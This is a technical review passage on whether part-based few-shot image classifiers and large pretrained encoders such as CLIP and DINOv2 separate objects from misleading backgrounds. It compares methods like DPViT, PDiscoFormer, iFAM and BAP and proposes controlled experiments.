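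The instructions for the code suggest that the masks came from RemBg instead, in which case the effect may be smaller. Measuring the gap on images made with hand-drawn outlines would settle the matter.

#### From nine familiar classes to new ones

ImageNet-9 also tests a different skill from few-shot classification. DPViT trains on thousands of labelled images of dogs and then classifies other dogs, so its foreground parts can learn what dogs look like. In a few-shot task, those parts would have to respond to an object from a new class, and the support images might all have similar backgrounds. The 5.9-point gap does not measure whether they can do this, because the test has no support set. Bhatt and colleagues do not report few-shot accuracy with altered backgrounds for any model.

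### Whether DPViT's foreground parts cover the object

A model can become more accurate without its parts becoming disentangled, so the claim about parts needs separate evidence. Bhatt and colleagues rely on pictures for this, showing the patches closest to a randomly chosen foreground part and a randomly chosen background part. In DPViT, the patches closest to the foreground part show pieces of objects and those closest to the background part show scenery, while the patches closest to ConstellationNet's parts mix the two. Bhatt and colleagues found no disentanglement in the model trained without masks.

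Their attention maps suggest that, in these examples, the part dictionary was the component that most needed masks to find the object. Without masks, the ordinary attention layers already found some of the relevant objects, but the layers that work on the part maps attended mainly to background. Training with masks mostly corrected this, although in one picture the part-based layers still confused a fish with red grass.

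Bhatt and colleagues do not report the average overlap between the foreground map and the object across a set of images, although they had the masks to calculate it. Pictures of a few patches can't show how often the separation fails, or whether it works as well for new classes as for the base classes.

They report two numbers about the part vectors in the dictionary, one for sparsity and one for how far the vectors are from being perpendicular. Training with masks hardly changed either number. The penalties designed to lower them reduced the first from 8.73 to 0.35 and the second from 24.61 to 0.56. Neither number measures where in an image the vectors respond, so a dictionary could score perfectly even if every part were on the background.

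Accuracy also fell when these numbers improved too much. Raising the weight of both penalties from 0.1 to 2.0 lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 72.4% with one shot and from 89.9% to 88.2% with five. Bhatt and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between interpretability and generalisation, and chose a weight of 0.5, which barely reduces accuracy.

### Part discovery with measured overlap

Outside few-shot learning, researchers who discover parts without part labels do measure the result. They use three main scores, usually given in per cent:

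- Foreground overlap is the area that the discovered foreground shares with the true one, divided by the area that either of them covers.
- Normalized mutual information (NMI) is a measure of how well the discovered part at a location predicts the part that a person labelled there.
- The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts the pairs of locations that both divisions put together or both keep apart, with a correction that gives a random division a score near zero.

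#### PDiscoFormer: background near the border

*PDiscoFormer* (Aniraj, Dantas et al., 2024) trains a model to find parts using only class labels. The model starts from DINOv2 and keeps most of it fixed. It has K vectors for foreground parts and one for the background. It assigns each patch almost entirely to the nearest of these vectors, then classifies the image from the foreground parts alone.

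Class labels don't tell the model which vector should represent the background. PDiscoFormer gets this information from an assumption about photographs, that every image has some background and that it is likely to be near the border. Each position (i, j) in an H × W grid of patches has a weight

m = 2((i − 1)/(H − 1) − ½)² + 2((j − 1)/(W − 1) − ½)²

which is 0 at the centre, ½ in the middle of an edge and 1 in a corner. If a_ij is the degree to which patch (i, j) belongs to the background vector, the loss for one image is

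−log max(m_ij a_ij)

apart from a slight smoothing of the values a_ij. The loss is zero if the background vector fully claims a corner, 0.69 if it claims only the middle of an edge, and very large if it claims only the centre. One corner is enough. Patches that resemble the corner then tend to join it, because their feature vectors lie near the same background vector.

Removing this loss left the background vector unused, and the model treated the background as one of its foreground parts. On CUB with 16 parts, ARI fell from 55.8 to 43.1 and classification accuracy from 88.7% to 83.6%. A dedicated background vector, class labels and a strong encoder were not enough to separate the background without a loss indicating where to find it.

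The assumption also depends on the encoder. When Aniraj and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, training collapsed on a flower dataset, with accuracy of 8% or less. PDiscoNet, an earlier method that assumes parts are small and compact, reached about 80% with the same ResNet.

The flower results also show that high accuracy is weak evidence of separation. With DINOv2 and eight parts, PDiscoNet classified 97.4% of flowers correctly, but its foreground overlapped the true one by only 13.2%. PDiscoFormer reached 99.6% accuracy and 69.6% overlap with the same number of parts, and 73.6% overlap with two. PDiscoNet assumes that parts are compact, which suits flowers badly, so its parts may have missed most of the flower rather than absorbed the background. In either case, its accuracy didn't reveal the failure, and few-shot accuracy is the main evidence for DPViT.

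#### MPAE: restoring hidden patches

Xia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints*, dispense with class labels too. Their method, MPAE, learns parts by repairing damaged images:

1. The program hides 90% of an image's patches and computes features for the rest.
2. A transformer looks at the whole image and produces one vector for each possible part and one for the background.
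3. A frozen DINOv2 encoder supplies features for every position. Their similarity to the part vectors determines which part each position belongs to.
4. The program fills each hidden position with the vector of its part, and a decoder tries to restore the original image.

Restoration is easier if a part covers a region of uniform appearance, such as a wing, so training moves part borders towards visible borders in the image. On CUB with 16 parts, MPAE scored 79.0 for NMI and 66.6 for ARI, compared with 73.4 and 55.8 for PDiscoFormer. With eight parts, MPAE scored 45.9 for ARI, compared with 28.3 for an older method that receives foreground masks, although the two methods differ in many other ways.

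MPAE therefore shows that a model can discover parts without masks, but not that parts alone are enough to pick out the object. It uses the same assumption about borders as PDiscoFormer and benefits from what DINOv2 learned in pretraining. Replacing DINOv2 with the encoder of the Segment Anything Model lowered NMI from 55.1 to 17.2 on PartImageNet, a collection of ImageNet photographs with labelled parts.

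One of Xia and colleagues' ablations suggests that separating the object and dividing it into parts are different tasks. They removed the loss that makes each part respond only to closely similar features. In the model with 50 parts, the average number of parts found in an image fell from 9.3 to 3.9, and sometimes the model merely outlined the whole object. Yet the scores improved, with NMI rising from 33.5 to 55.7 and ARI from 65.1 to 76.5 in the model with eight parts. Xia and colleagues warn that such a model has failed at part discovery despite its better scores. But a classifier may need only an outline of the whole object to exclude the background.

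#### Attention limited to the discovered parts

iFAM, the later model by Aniraj and colleagues, uses PDiscoFormer as the network that selects the foreground patches. Its results provide the nearest thing to a test of whether the division into parts matters once the background is gone.

On ImageNet-9, iFAM had a background gap of 2.4 points and an accuracy of 91.1% on Mixed-Rand, both better than DPViT's. Aniraj and colleagues used a single foreground part for this dataset because its nine classes have no common set of parts. With one part, the model only separates foreground from background. The comparison with DPViT is not controlled, since iFAM starts from a larger encoder with far more pretraining, but the result shows that a small gap doesn't require a dictionary of object parts.

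They also trained models on CUB and tested them on birds with misleading backgrounds, a test called Waterbird200.

| Model | Accuracy on Waterbird200 (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, whole image | 68.4 |
| Mask from a supervised segmentation model, applied to late features | 74.8 |
| PDiscoFormer, 4 parts | 76.0 |
| iFAM, 4 parts | 86.1 |
| iFAM, 8 or 16 parts | 86.2 |
| Mask from a supervised segmentation model, applied to the input | 88.8 |

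Going from 4 parts to 16 made no difference, and a good mask without any parts did better than all the part-based models. The classifier's access to the background mattered most. PDiscoFormer finds much the same parts as iFAM but computes their features from the whole image, and it scored ten points lower.

A version of iFAM with a single foreground part reached only 80.2%, but this is not clear evidence in favour of parts, because Aniraj and colleagues also removed the losses that shape the parts, including the one that ties the background to the border. The drop could come entirely from losing the assumptions those losses encode. The ImageNet-9 result makes this more plausible, because it came from a model with one part and the usual losses.

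With more parts, a model can even start using the background again. In MetaShift, a test with cats and dogs, most training photographs show cats indoors and dogs outdoors, while all the test photographs are indoors. Accuracy on the harder animal fell from 88.6% with four parts to 78.8% with eight. One of the eight parts represented indoor furnishings, presumably because they helped to identify cats. When Aniraj and colleagues excluded that part, accuracy rose to 81.7%. Although the dictionary of parts made this problem possible, it has an advantage over a plain mask, because a person can find and remove such a part by looking at a few images.

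Parts can still be a good way to get a mask. On the hardest combination of bird and background in Waterbirds, iFAM reached 97.0% accuracy, almost the same as with correct masks. The same kind of classifier reached 95.2% with masks from FOUND, a program that detects salient objects. iFAM trains both networks together, so it can improve its selection during training, whereas FOUND's masks are fixed in advance.

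#### Which methods receive a foreground signal

| Method | Labels and masks in training | Other information about the background | Evidence of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstellationNet | class labels | none | example pictures |
| DPViT | class labels and rough masks | none | example pictures, background gap |
| PDiscoFormer | class labels | border assumption, DINOv2 | overlap and part scores |
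| MPAE | none | border assumption, DINOv2 | part scores |
| iFAM | class labels | border assumption, DINOv2 | background gap, other changed backgrounds |

All the methods shown by measurement to separate object from background well receive some signal about which regions are foreground. This signal can be a mask or an assumption that the image's borders are background. The assumption requires no annotation and works well on photographs with a central subject, but it could fail on a close-up that fills the frame or on a medical image with no natural border.

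### Why some assumption is necessary

A theorem about a related problem helps explain this pattern. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that try to recover the independent factors behind a dataset, such as an object's shape and colour, without labels. They proved that this is impossible without built-in assumptions (inductive biases) about both the model and the data.

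The reason is that different factors can produce exactly the same data. Suppose that the fox signal F and the snow signal S from the earlier example of entangled parts are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. The entangled responses, rescaled, are

A = (F + S)/√2 and B = (F − S)/√2

Like F and S, A and B are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, and the two pairs carry the same information. The images alone therefore give no basis for choosing the disentangled pair. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors, and to distributions other than the normal. For every such set, infinitely many entangled sets fit the data equally well.

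The example becomes worse if foxes usually appear on snow. F and S are then correlated, but as long as they vary by the same amount, A and B are not:

Cov(F + S, F − S) = Var(F) − Var(S) = 0

A method that looks for independent factors would therefore select the entangled pair. Separating object from background is desirable because the two are correlated, but that correlation also makes independence a poor criterion for separating them.

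The theorem doesn't apply directly to most part-based classifiers. ConstellationNet and DPViT learn from class labels, and even the structure of a convolutional network or a vision transformer is an inductive bias. But labels help much less if the background predicts them almost as well as the animal does.

The theorem also does not favour masks over other assumptions. PDiscoFormer and MPAE do not contradict it, because they assume that background lies near the border and that parts form connected regions. But it does count against the idea that using a dictionary is enough to separate object from background. Anyone who claims that a dictionary separates them has to say which assumption makes this possible and whether it holds for the images.

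Locatello and colleagues also found in experiments that more disentangled representations did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks. This is a reason for caution in few-shot learning, where the main purpose is to need fewer examples. But the result may not apply to part-based models, because the factors in the experiments were not object parts, and the experiments did not study misleading backgrounds, where separation should help most.

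*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a later paper on the same work, reports that measures of disentanglement do not always agree on which models are disentangled. Scores for parts can also disagree. When Xia and colleagues removed the border assumption from MPAE with eight parts, NMI fell by 2.6 points while ARI rose by 8.2.

### An experiment that would separate parts from masks

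None of these studies compares models with and without parts, and with and without masks, on few-shot tasks with controlled backgrounds. DPViT's design makes this comparison fairly easy. The comparison would need four models with the same encoder, pretraining and base classes.

| | Without masks | With masks |
|---|---|---|
| Without parts | ordinary vision transformer | one foreground vector and one background vector |
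| With 64 parts | vision transformer with parts | DPViT |

Bhatt and colleagues' work does not include the model in the upper right. Its two vectors would produce a foreground map and a background map, which the mask loss would compare with the masks as in DPViT. The foreground map would also dim the background for the student in the second stage. This model would get all the information in the masks but have no vocabulary of parts.

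The models with parts should share parameters between their two kinds of attention layer, so that extra capacity doesn't confound the comparison. Sharing them lowered DPViT's accuracy by only 0.2 points.

The test tasks would use novel classes, with objects cut out along hand-drawn outlines so that the test images don't share an extractor with the training masks. In a task with foxes and wolves, every support fox would stand on snow and every support wolf on grass. Each query fox would appear on snow, sand and grass, at the same size and in the same position. The difference in accuracy between snow and grass would be a background gap for few-shot classification. Accuracy on sand would show how much of that gap comes from losing a helpful cue and how much from gaining a misleading one. The researchers should also measure how much each model's foreground map overlaps with the hand-drawn outline,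 for both novel and base classes.

The differences may be small, so the experiment would need more tasks than usual. With 600 tasks, Bhatt and colleagues had a margin of error of 0.45 points for one-shot accuracy on miniImageNet. With 10,000 tasks, it would be about 0.11 points. The experiment should test every model on the same tasks. It should also train each model several times, because these margins account only for the choice of tasks, not for variation between training runs.

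If parts separate the object from the background, both models in the bottom row should have smaller gaps than the models above them, with or without masks. If masks do the separating, both models in the right-hand column should have small gaps, and the one with two vectors should do about as well as DPViT. DPViT might also beat both models that have only one component by more than their separate gains would predict. That result would support Bhatt and colleagues' view that parts help a model ignore the background, but only after masks have identified it.

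## Whether large pretrained encoders remove the problem

DPViT and most competing methods learned their features from a few dozen base classes. Few-shot classifiers now often start from a frozen encoder, such as CLIP or a DINO model, pretrained on many millions of images. If such encoders represent an object well on any background, the choice between parts and masks may now matter less.

### What changed

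Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, fitted a linear classifier to DINOv2 features using one randomly chosen photograph from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the classifier reached 50.3% accuracy. Prototypical networks scored about the same in 2017 with only five classes to choose from. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which feature quality mattered more than the method used to adapt the features to a new task.

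The original CLIP trained on 400 million captioned images, which very probably include malamutes and electric guitars. Such classes are "novel" only in that the classifier gets few labelled examples of them. The pretraining images probably also show malamutes on snow, sand and carpets, so the encoder is less likely to associate the dog with snow. However, a support set can still mislead the classifier.

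### How much these encoders depend on the background

CLIP's accuracy still depends on the background despite large-scale pretraining. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water.

Later figures for CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, meaning its accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, vary widely. Without any training on the dataset, CLIP scored 31.5% in the tests by Roder and Schweighofer, 51.3% in Zaazou and Thomas (2026), *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, and 83.6% in the work on OCCAM, which used a large version of CLIP. Differences in the model and in the wording of the class names probably explain much of this spread. A figure for one version of CLIP is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of another.

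Bersch and colleagues measured the effect in finer steps by pasting ImageNet objects onto backgrounds from other classes and ranking the pairs by how differently ten ImageNet classifiers represent the two classes. For all 35 models, including CLIP, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the least closely related pairs than on the most closely related ones. The result depends on how one measures the difference between classes, since rankings based on WordNet or on CLIP's text vectors gave different curves. Some backgrounds, more often human surroundings than nature scenes, had the opposite effect.

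They also looked inside one vision transformer. In some of its errors, many patches pointed to the right class but the class token did not. Reranking the answers with the patch information raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, though they tested this on the same images they used to develop the procedure. This gives some support to classifiers that compare patches. However, in most of the extra errors on unrelated backgrounds, the patches contained little evidence of the object either.

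The training method matters as well as the amount of data. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removed one patch at a time and recorded how far the model's confidence in the correct class fell. They then divided the largest fall from removing a patch outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall from removing one inside it. On images that all their models classified correctly, this ratio averaged 0.35 for the original DINO, 0.64 for a supervised transformer and 0.68 for one trained to restore hidden patches.

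DINO's advantage mostly disappeared on harder images, those that at least one model got wrong. The three averages on these images were between 0.83 and 0.94, but DINO's average for small objects was 1.47. These results are from ImageNet rather than few-shot tasks, and a patch outside the box isn't always irrelevant. They still suggest that DINO features are least reliable when the object is small and the background fills most of the image.

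Newer encoders have improved further. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a linear classifier trained on all of ImageNet scores 13 points higher on ObjectNet, which varies backgrounds and viewpoints, when it uses DINOv3 features instead of DINOv2 features. Part of that gain may come from handling viewpoints better. Results on CounterAnimals may likewise reflect more than reliance on the background. In *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the animals in common surroundings and 46.6% of those in uncommon ones, but the share attributable to reliance on the background was almost the same in both sets, at around 6%.

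### Image features as a sum of object and background

Zaazou and Thomas propose a simple account of how CLIP-like encoders represent a scene. If v_a is the feature vector of an object alone, v_b that of a background alone and v_ab that of the object pasted onto the background, then v_ab should point in roughly the same direction as v_a + v_b. Their additivity score is

S = cos(v_ab, v_a + v_b)

Zaazou and Thomas averaged a score over 300,000 combinations of everyday objects and scenes. Among transformers of similar size, SigLIP 2 scored 0.91 and CLIP 0.82, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for supervised ImageNet models and 0.66 for DINOv2. Zaazou and Thomas conclude that vision-language models still strongly encode backgrounds in their features.

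The score is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Take an encoder that ignores the background completely, so that v_ab = v_a. If c is the cosine similarity of v_a and v_b, its score is

S = √((1 + c)/2)

which is 0.71 when the two vectors are perpendicular and 0.87 when c is 0.5. Zaazou and Thomas themselves note that the vectors of natural images all lie within a narrow cone, so c is probably well above zero. An encoder that ignored the object would get the same score. A high value therefore fits the additive account, but doesn't establish how much of the vector comes from the background.

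Where additivity holds, the fox and wolf example applies to real encoders with little change. Let a_fox and a_wolf be the animals' contributions to the feature vector, and b_snow and b_grass those of the backgrounds. With one support image of a fox on snow and one of a wolf on grass, a query fox on grass lies at squared distance ‖b_grass − b_snow‖² from the fox prototype and ‖a_fox − a_wolf‖² from the wolf prototype. The classifier mislabels the query whenever the two backgrounds are further apart than the two animals. Better pretraining can move foxes and wolves further apart, but it has less room to separate two species of sparrow.

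### Training an encoder to ignore backgrounds

Averaging removes the background from such a sum if the background keeps changing. Zaazou and Thomas use this in a method called Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP), which has two phases:

1. A frozen copy of the encoder processes one cut-out object on K random backgrounds. The average of the K feature vectors, rescaled to length one, becomes the object's anchor. The anchor still includes an average background, but this is the same for every class. The random remainder has a variance that shrinks in proportion to 1/K.
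2. A trainable copy learns to map the object to its anchor on any background. The loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the anchor.

The encoder then stays fixed while a linear classifier is trained on the full Waterbirds training set. This set has two versions, with either 95% or 100% of the birds on their usual background. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

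| Encoder | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.6 | 24.5 | 67.4 | 21.9 |
| Trained to classify the same pasted images | 82.7 | 71.4 | 88.3 | 76.8 |
| BAP | 92.1 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |

The top row is relevant to few-shot learning, even though the classifiers were trained on thousands of labelled images. When every training bird has its usual background, a classifier with strong features and plenty of data still misclassifies about three quarters of the hardest group. A support set in which all the foxes stand on snow also ties the class to one background, and it has far fewer images.

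The middle row controls for exposure to pasted birds, and BAP clearly beats it. The choice of anchors also matters. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with two arbitrary vectors, one per class, the encoder reached 90.2% on pasted images like those it was trained on but only 11.7% on real-world images.

BAP's training images and Waterbirds both consist of birds pasted onto backgrounds, so the tests on real photographs are more informative. On two pairs of bird species from CounterAnimals, BAP improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the original encoders. On NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by context, it gained 30 points in telling cars from trucks when all the training cars were on grass and all the training trucks were on water. The objects used for BAP included other vehicles but no trucks, so this is the closest the study comes to testing novel classes.

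The method needs only a few masks, and they don't have to be very good. With 50 cut-out objects, each placed on at least 16 backgrounds, it came within 3% of its result with about 5,000. Replacing the outlines with bounding boxes lowered worst-group accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5%.

BAP also loses some ability to recognise scenes, by design. That would be a bad tradeoff for a general few-shot encoder, because some classes are scenes, such as "alp" and "lakeside" in ImageNet.

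### Swapping backgrounds and guiding relevance

AutoBackSwap, the background-swapping method of Roder and Schweighofer, changes the classifier's training images and leaves the pretraining unchanged. The main experiments fine-tune a pretrained ResNet-50 on a full training set, so the encoder isn't frozen. The network that finds the foreground was trained on 287 Waterbirds images with a label for each patch, and on 400 images for Spawrious.

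The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. For the Waterbirds column, the training set has no birds on unusual backgrounds. The Spawrious column uses the variant with two backgrounds per breed and the hardest test. Spurious Vehicles is a new set of generated images with four kinds of vehicle in four settings. The comparison method, by Chang and colleagues (2021), requires a mask for every training image.

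| Method | Waterbirds | Spawrious | Spurious Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33.4 | 51.3 | 9.5 |
| Chang and colleagues | 79.1 | 66.7 | 87.5 |
| AutoBackSwap | 92.2 | 64.3 | 87.2 |
| CLIP, without training | 31.5 | 79.9 | not reported |

CLIP beats the specialised methods on Spawrious but fails badly on Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that dogs are common in CLIP's pretraining data and that the Spawrious backgrounds have no strong link to particular breeds outside the dataset. If they are right, pretraining helps when its data covers the classes well, and it may not help with medical or industrial images.

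The method works with rough masks as long as they cover too much rather than too little. Labelling a patch as foreground if it contained even one pixel of the bird made little difference, but labelling only patches wholly inside the bird sharply lowered worst-group accuracy. Filling the hole left by the object with the image's average colour, rather than with a generative model, lowered accuracy by only about two points.

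Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, instead change which regions an existing classifier relies on. A language model proposes visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak" for a bird. Grounded-SAM then outlines them in the training images, and the union of the outlines forms the mask. An attribution method traces the classifier's output back to the image and gives each location p a relevance Φ_p between 0 and 1. Fine-tuning minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

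- the average of −log Φ_p inside the mask
- the average of −log(1 − Φ_p) outside it

A third term keeps the classifier confident in its predictions. The fine-tuning set has only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes, but this is not few-shot classification because the models had already trained on all of ImageNet.

With a standard vision transformer, accuracy rose from 16.1% to 26.1% on ImageNet-A and from 35.1% to 42.3% on ObjectNet. The gains were about as large for classes left out of the fine-tuning. Elisha and colleagues' main results are for overall accuracy, not worst-group accuracy, so they aren't comparable with the figures for BAP or AutoBackSwap.

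Elisha and colleagues argue that masks made from concepts work better than masks of the whole object. Whole-object masks reached 24.1% on ImageNet-A and 41.7% on ObjectNet. The difference on ImageNet-A is smaller than it seems, because the concept-based method's score for the same model varies between 24.1% and 27.8% across their experiments. In the ablation, removing the term that rewards relevance inside the mask changed accuracy on ImageNet-A by 0.01 points, while removing the term that penalises relevance outside it lowered accuracy by 5 points. On that dataset, at least, the gain came from excluding the background. Because the mask is a union of concepts, the training signal doesn't separate a beak from a wing.

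### Splitting patches by their similarity to class names

CLIP can find the foreground without a segmentation program. Because its image and text vectors are comparable, a program can find the class name that each patch most resembles. Few-shot methods for detecting unknown classes use this technique. Their classifier learns from a few images of the known classes and has to reject photographs of anything else.

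*Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for separating foreground from background. For each patch of a training image, the program ranks all the known classes by their similarity to the patch. The patch counts as foreground if the image's true class is among the top κ, and as background otherwise. Training then adjusts the text prompts so that background patches resemble all the classes equally, which should stop the classifier from treating grass as evidence for "dog".

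Li and colleagues identify two weaknesses. The standard loss treats all background patches alike, although grass behind a dog matters more than an aeroplane that happens to be there. A foreground patch may also match the wrong class, as a husky's ear matches "wolf". Their method, FoBoR, gives more weight to background patches that CLIP's attention links closely to the image's overall representation. It also finds the foreground patches most similar to confusable classes and trains the model to make uncertain predictions for them.

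These results are few-shot, with one or 16 images for each of 1,000 classes. The usual measure is the share of unknown images that a detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the known ones. With one image per class, FoBoR lowered this share from 35.5% to 33.8% for one existing method, LoCoOp, and from 35.1% to 31.5% for another, Mambo. The gains for LoCoOp were larger when the unknown images were scenes, but the error rose from 22.7% to 27.9% on photographs of plants and animals. Rejecting a photograph of a landscape is also a different skill from recognising a fox on grass, which Li and colleagues did not test.

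FoBoR doesn't address a more basic problem with the split. If CLIP associates snow with huskies, "husky" may be among the top classes for a patch of snow. The rule would then label the snow as foreground, so the most misleading backgrounds are also the most likely to escape suppression.

The rule also depends on having many classes. With M classes, a patch that resembles no class in particular passes with probability κ/M. For five classes and κ = 2, that is 40%, so a method for 5-way tasks would need to compare patches with a longer list of class names. It would also need another rule for the queries, because their true class is unknown.

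Matching patches between images doesn't require class names, but it can produce false matches. *INSID3* (2026), which uses DINOv3 to segment an object in one image given a marked example in another, found that patches can match merely because they occupy the same position, especially on plain backgrounds. Removing the positional component from the features reduces these false matches. With that correction, one outlined fox could be enough to outline foxes in other images without further training.

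### Few-shot classifiers on frozen encoders

The studies differ in how much labelled data the classifier gets and in whether anyone controlled the backgrounds.

| Study | Labelled images | Backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Zaazou and Thomas | full training sets | controlled in training and testing |
| Roder and Schweighofer | full training sets | controlled in training and testing |
| Elisha and colleagues | all of ImageNet, then 1,500 images | varied in testing |
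| Kang and colleagues | all of ImageNet | not altered |
| Li and colleagues | 1 or 16 per class | not controlled |
| Cazenavette and colleagues | 1 per class | shifted between training and testing |

None of these studies runs standard few-shot tasks on a frozen encoder while controlling the backgrounds of both the support images and the queries. FewSTAB and MetaCoCo provide suitable tasks, so the experiment would take little work.

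The closest test uses the setup of Cazenavette and colleagues, who study how to compress a dataset into one synthetic image per class. As a baseline, they train linear classifiers on one real image per class, the one whose features are closest to the class average. *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models* (2026) reports that on Spawrious, this baseline had an average accuracy of 48.4% across frozen encoders, compared with 53.6% for the full training set. Random guessing among the four breeds would give 25%.

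Thousands of extra images thus added only about five points. Yet CLIP, given only the breed names, averaged between 92% and 97% on the Spawrious tests of Roder and Schweighofer. The two results may come from different versions of the dataset and of CLIP, so the size of the contrast is uncertain. The contrast still suggests that the features contain enough information to tell the breeds apart, and that the labelled images led the classifier to rely on other information.

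This is still not a proper few-shot test. Choosing the most typical image requires seeing the whole training set, and a typical image probably has the typical background. There is also no matching test with unchanged backgrounds, so one can't calculate a background gap. The same kind of experiment on Waterbirds gave 78% to 79% accuracy with one synthetic image per class. This apparently better result may mean little, because landbirds make up 77% of the ordinary training set, and if they are as common in the test set, a classifier that always answered "landbird" would do nearly as well.

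### When the support images share a background

Pretrained encoders separate many classes far better than ResNet-12 did, and segmentation programs now produce masks with almost no effort, as in the cropping experiments with the Segment Anything Model. Both make mistakes less likely in an ordinary task, where the support images show a mixture of backgrounds.

When every support image of a fox shows snow, a pretrained encoder cannot determine from those images whether the label refers to the fox or the snow. It can favour the fox, as BAP does by making backgrounds hard to detect, but this preference is fixed before the encoder receives the labels. It is therefore right for foxes but wrong for a class such as "alp", where the label refers to the landscape.

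The class name can provide the missing information. *Text Is Just Another Shot* treats the text vector of a name as if it were a further support image. In the toy example, suppose the name "fox" has the vector (f, 0, 0, 0), with no background, and that names contribute a share λ of each prototype. If all the foxes stand on snow and all the wolves on grass, the classifier gets a fox on grass wrong only when w exceeds

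f/√(1 − λ)

Giving the name the same weight as the images raises the threshold from f to 1.41f, but adding more images of foxes on snow doesn't change it.

A class name helps less if it is itself associated with a background. CLIP learned its text vectors from captions, and captions that mention foxes may often mention snow. The names in Waterbirds are an extreme case, because "waterbird" and "landbird" contain the words for the backgrounds. This may be one reason CLIP does much worse on Waterbirds than on the dog breeds in Spawrious.
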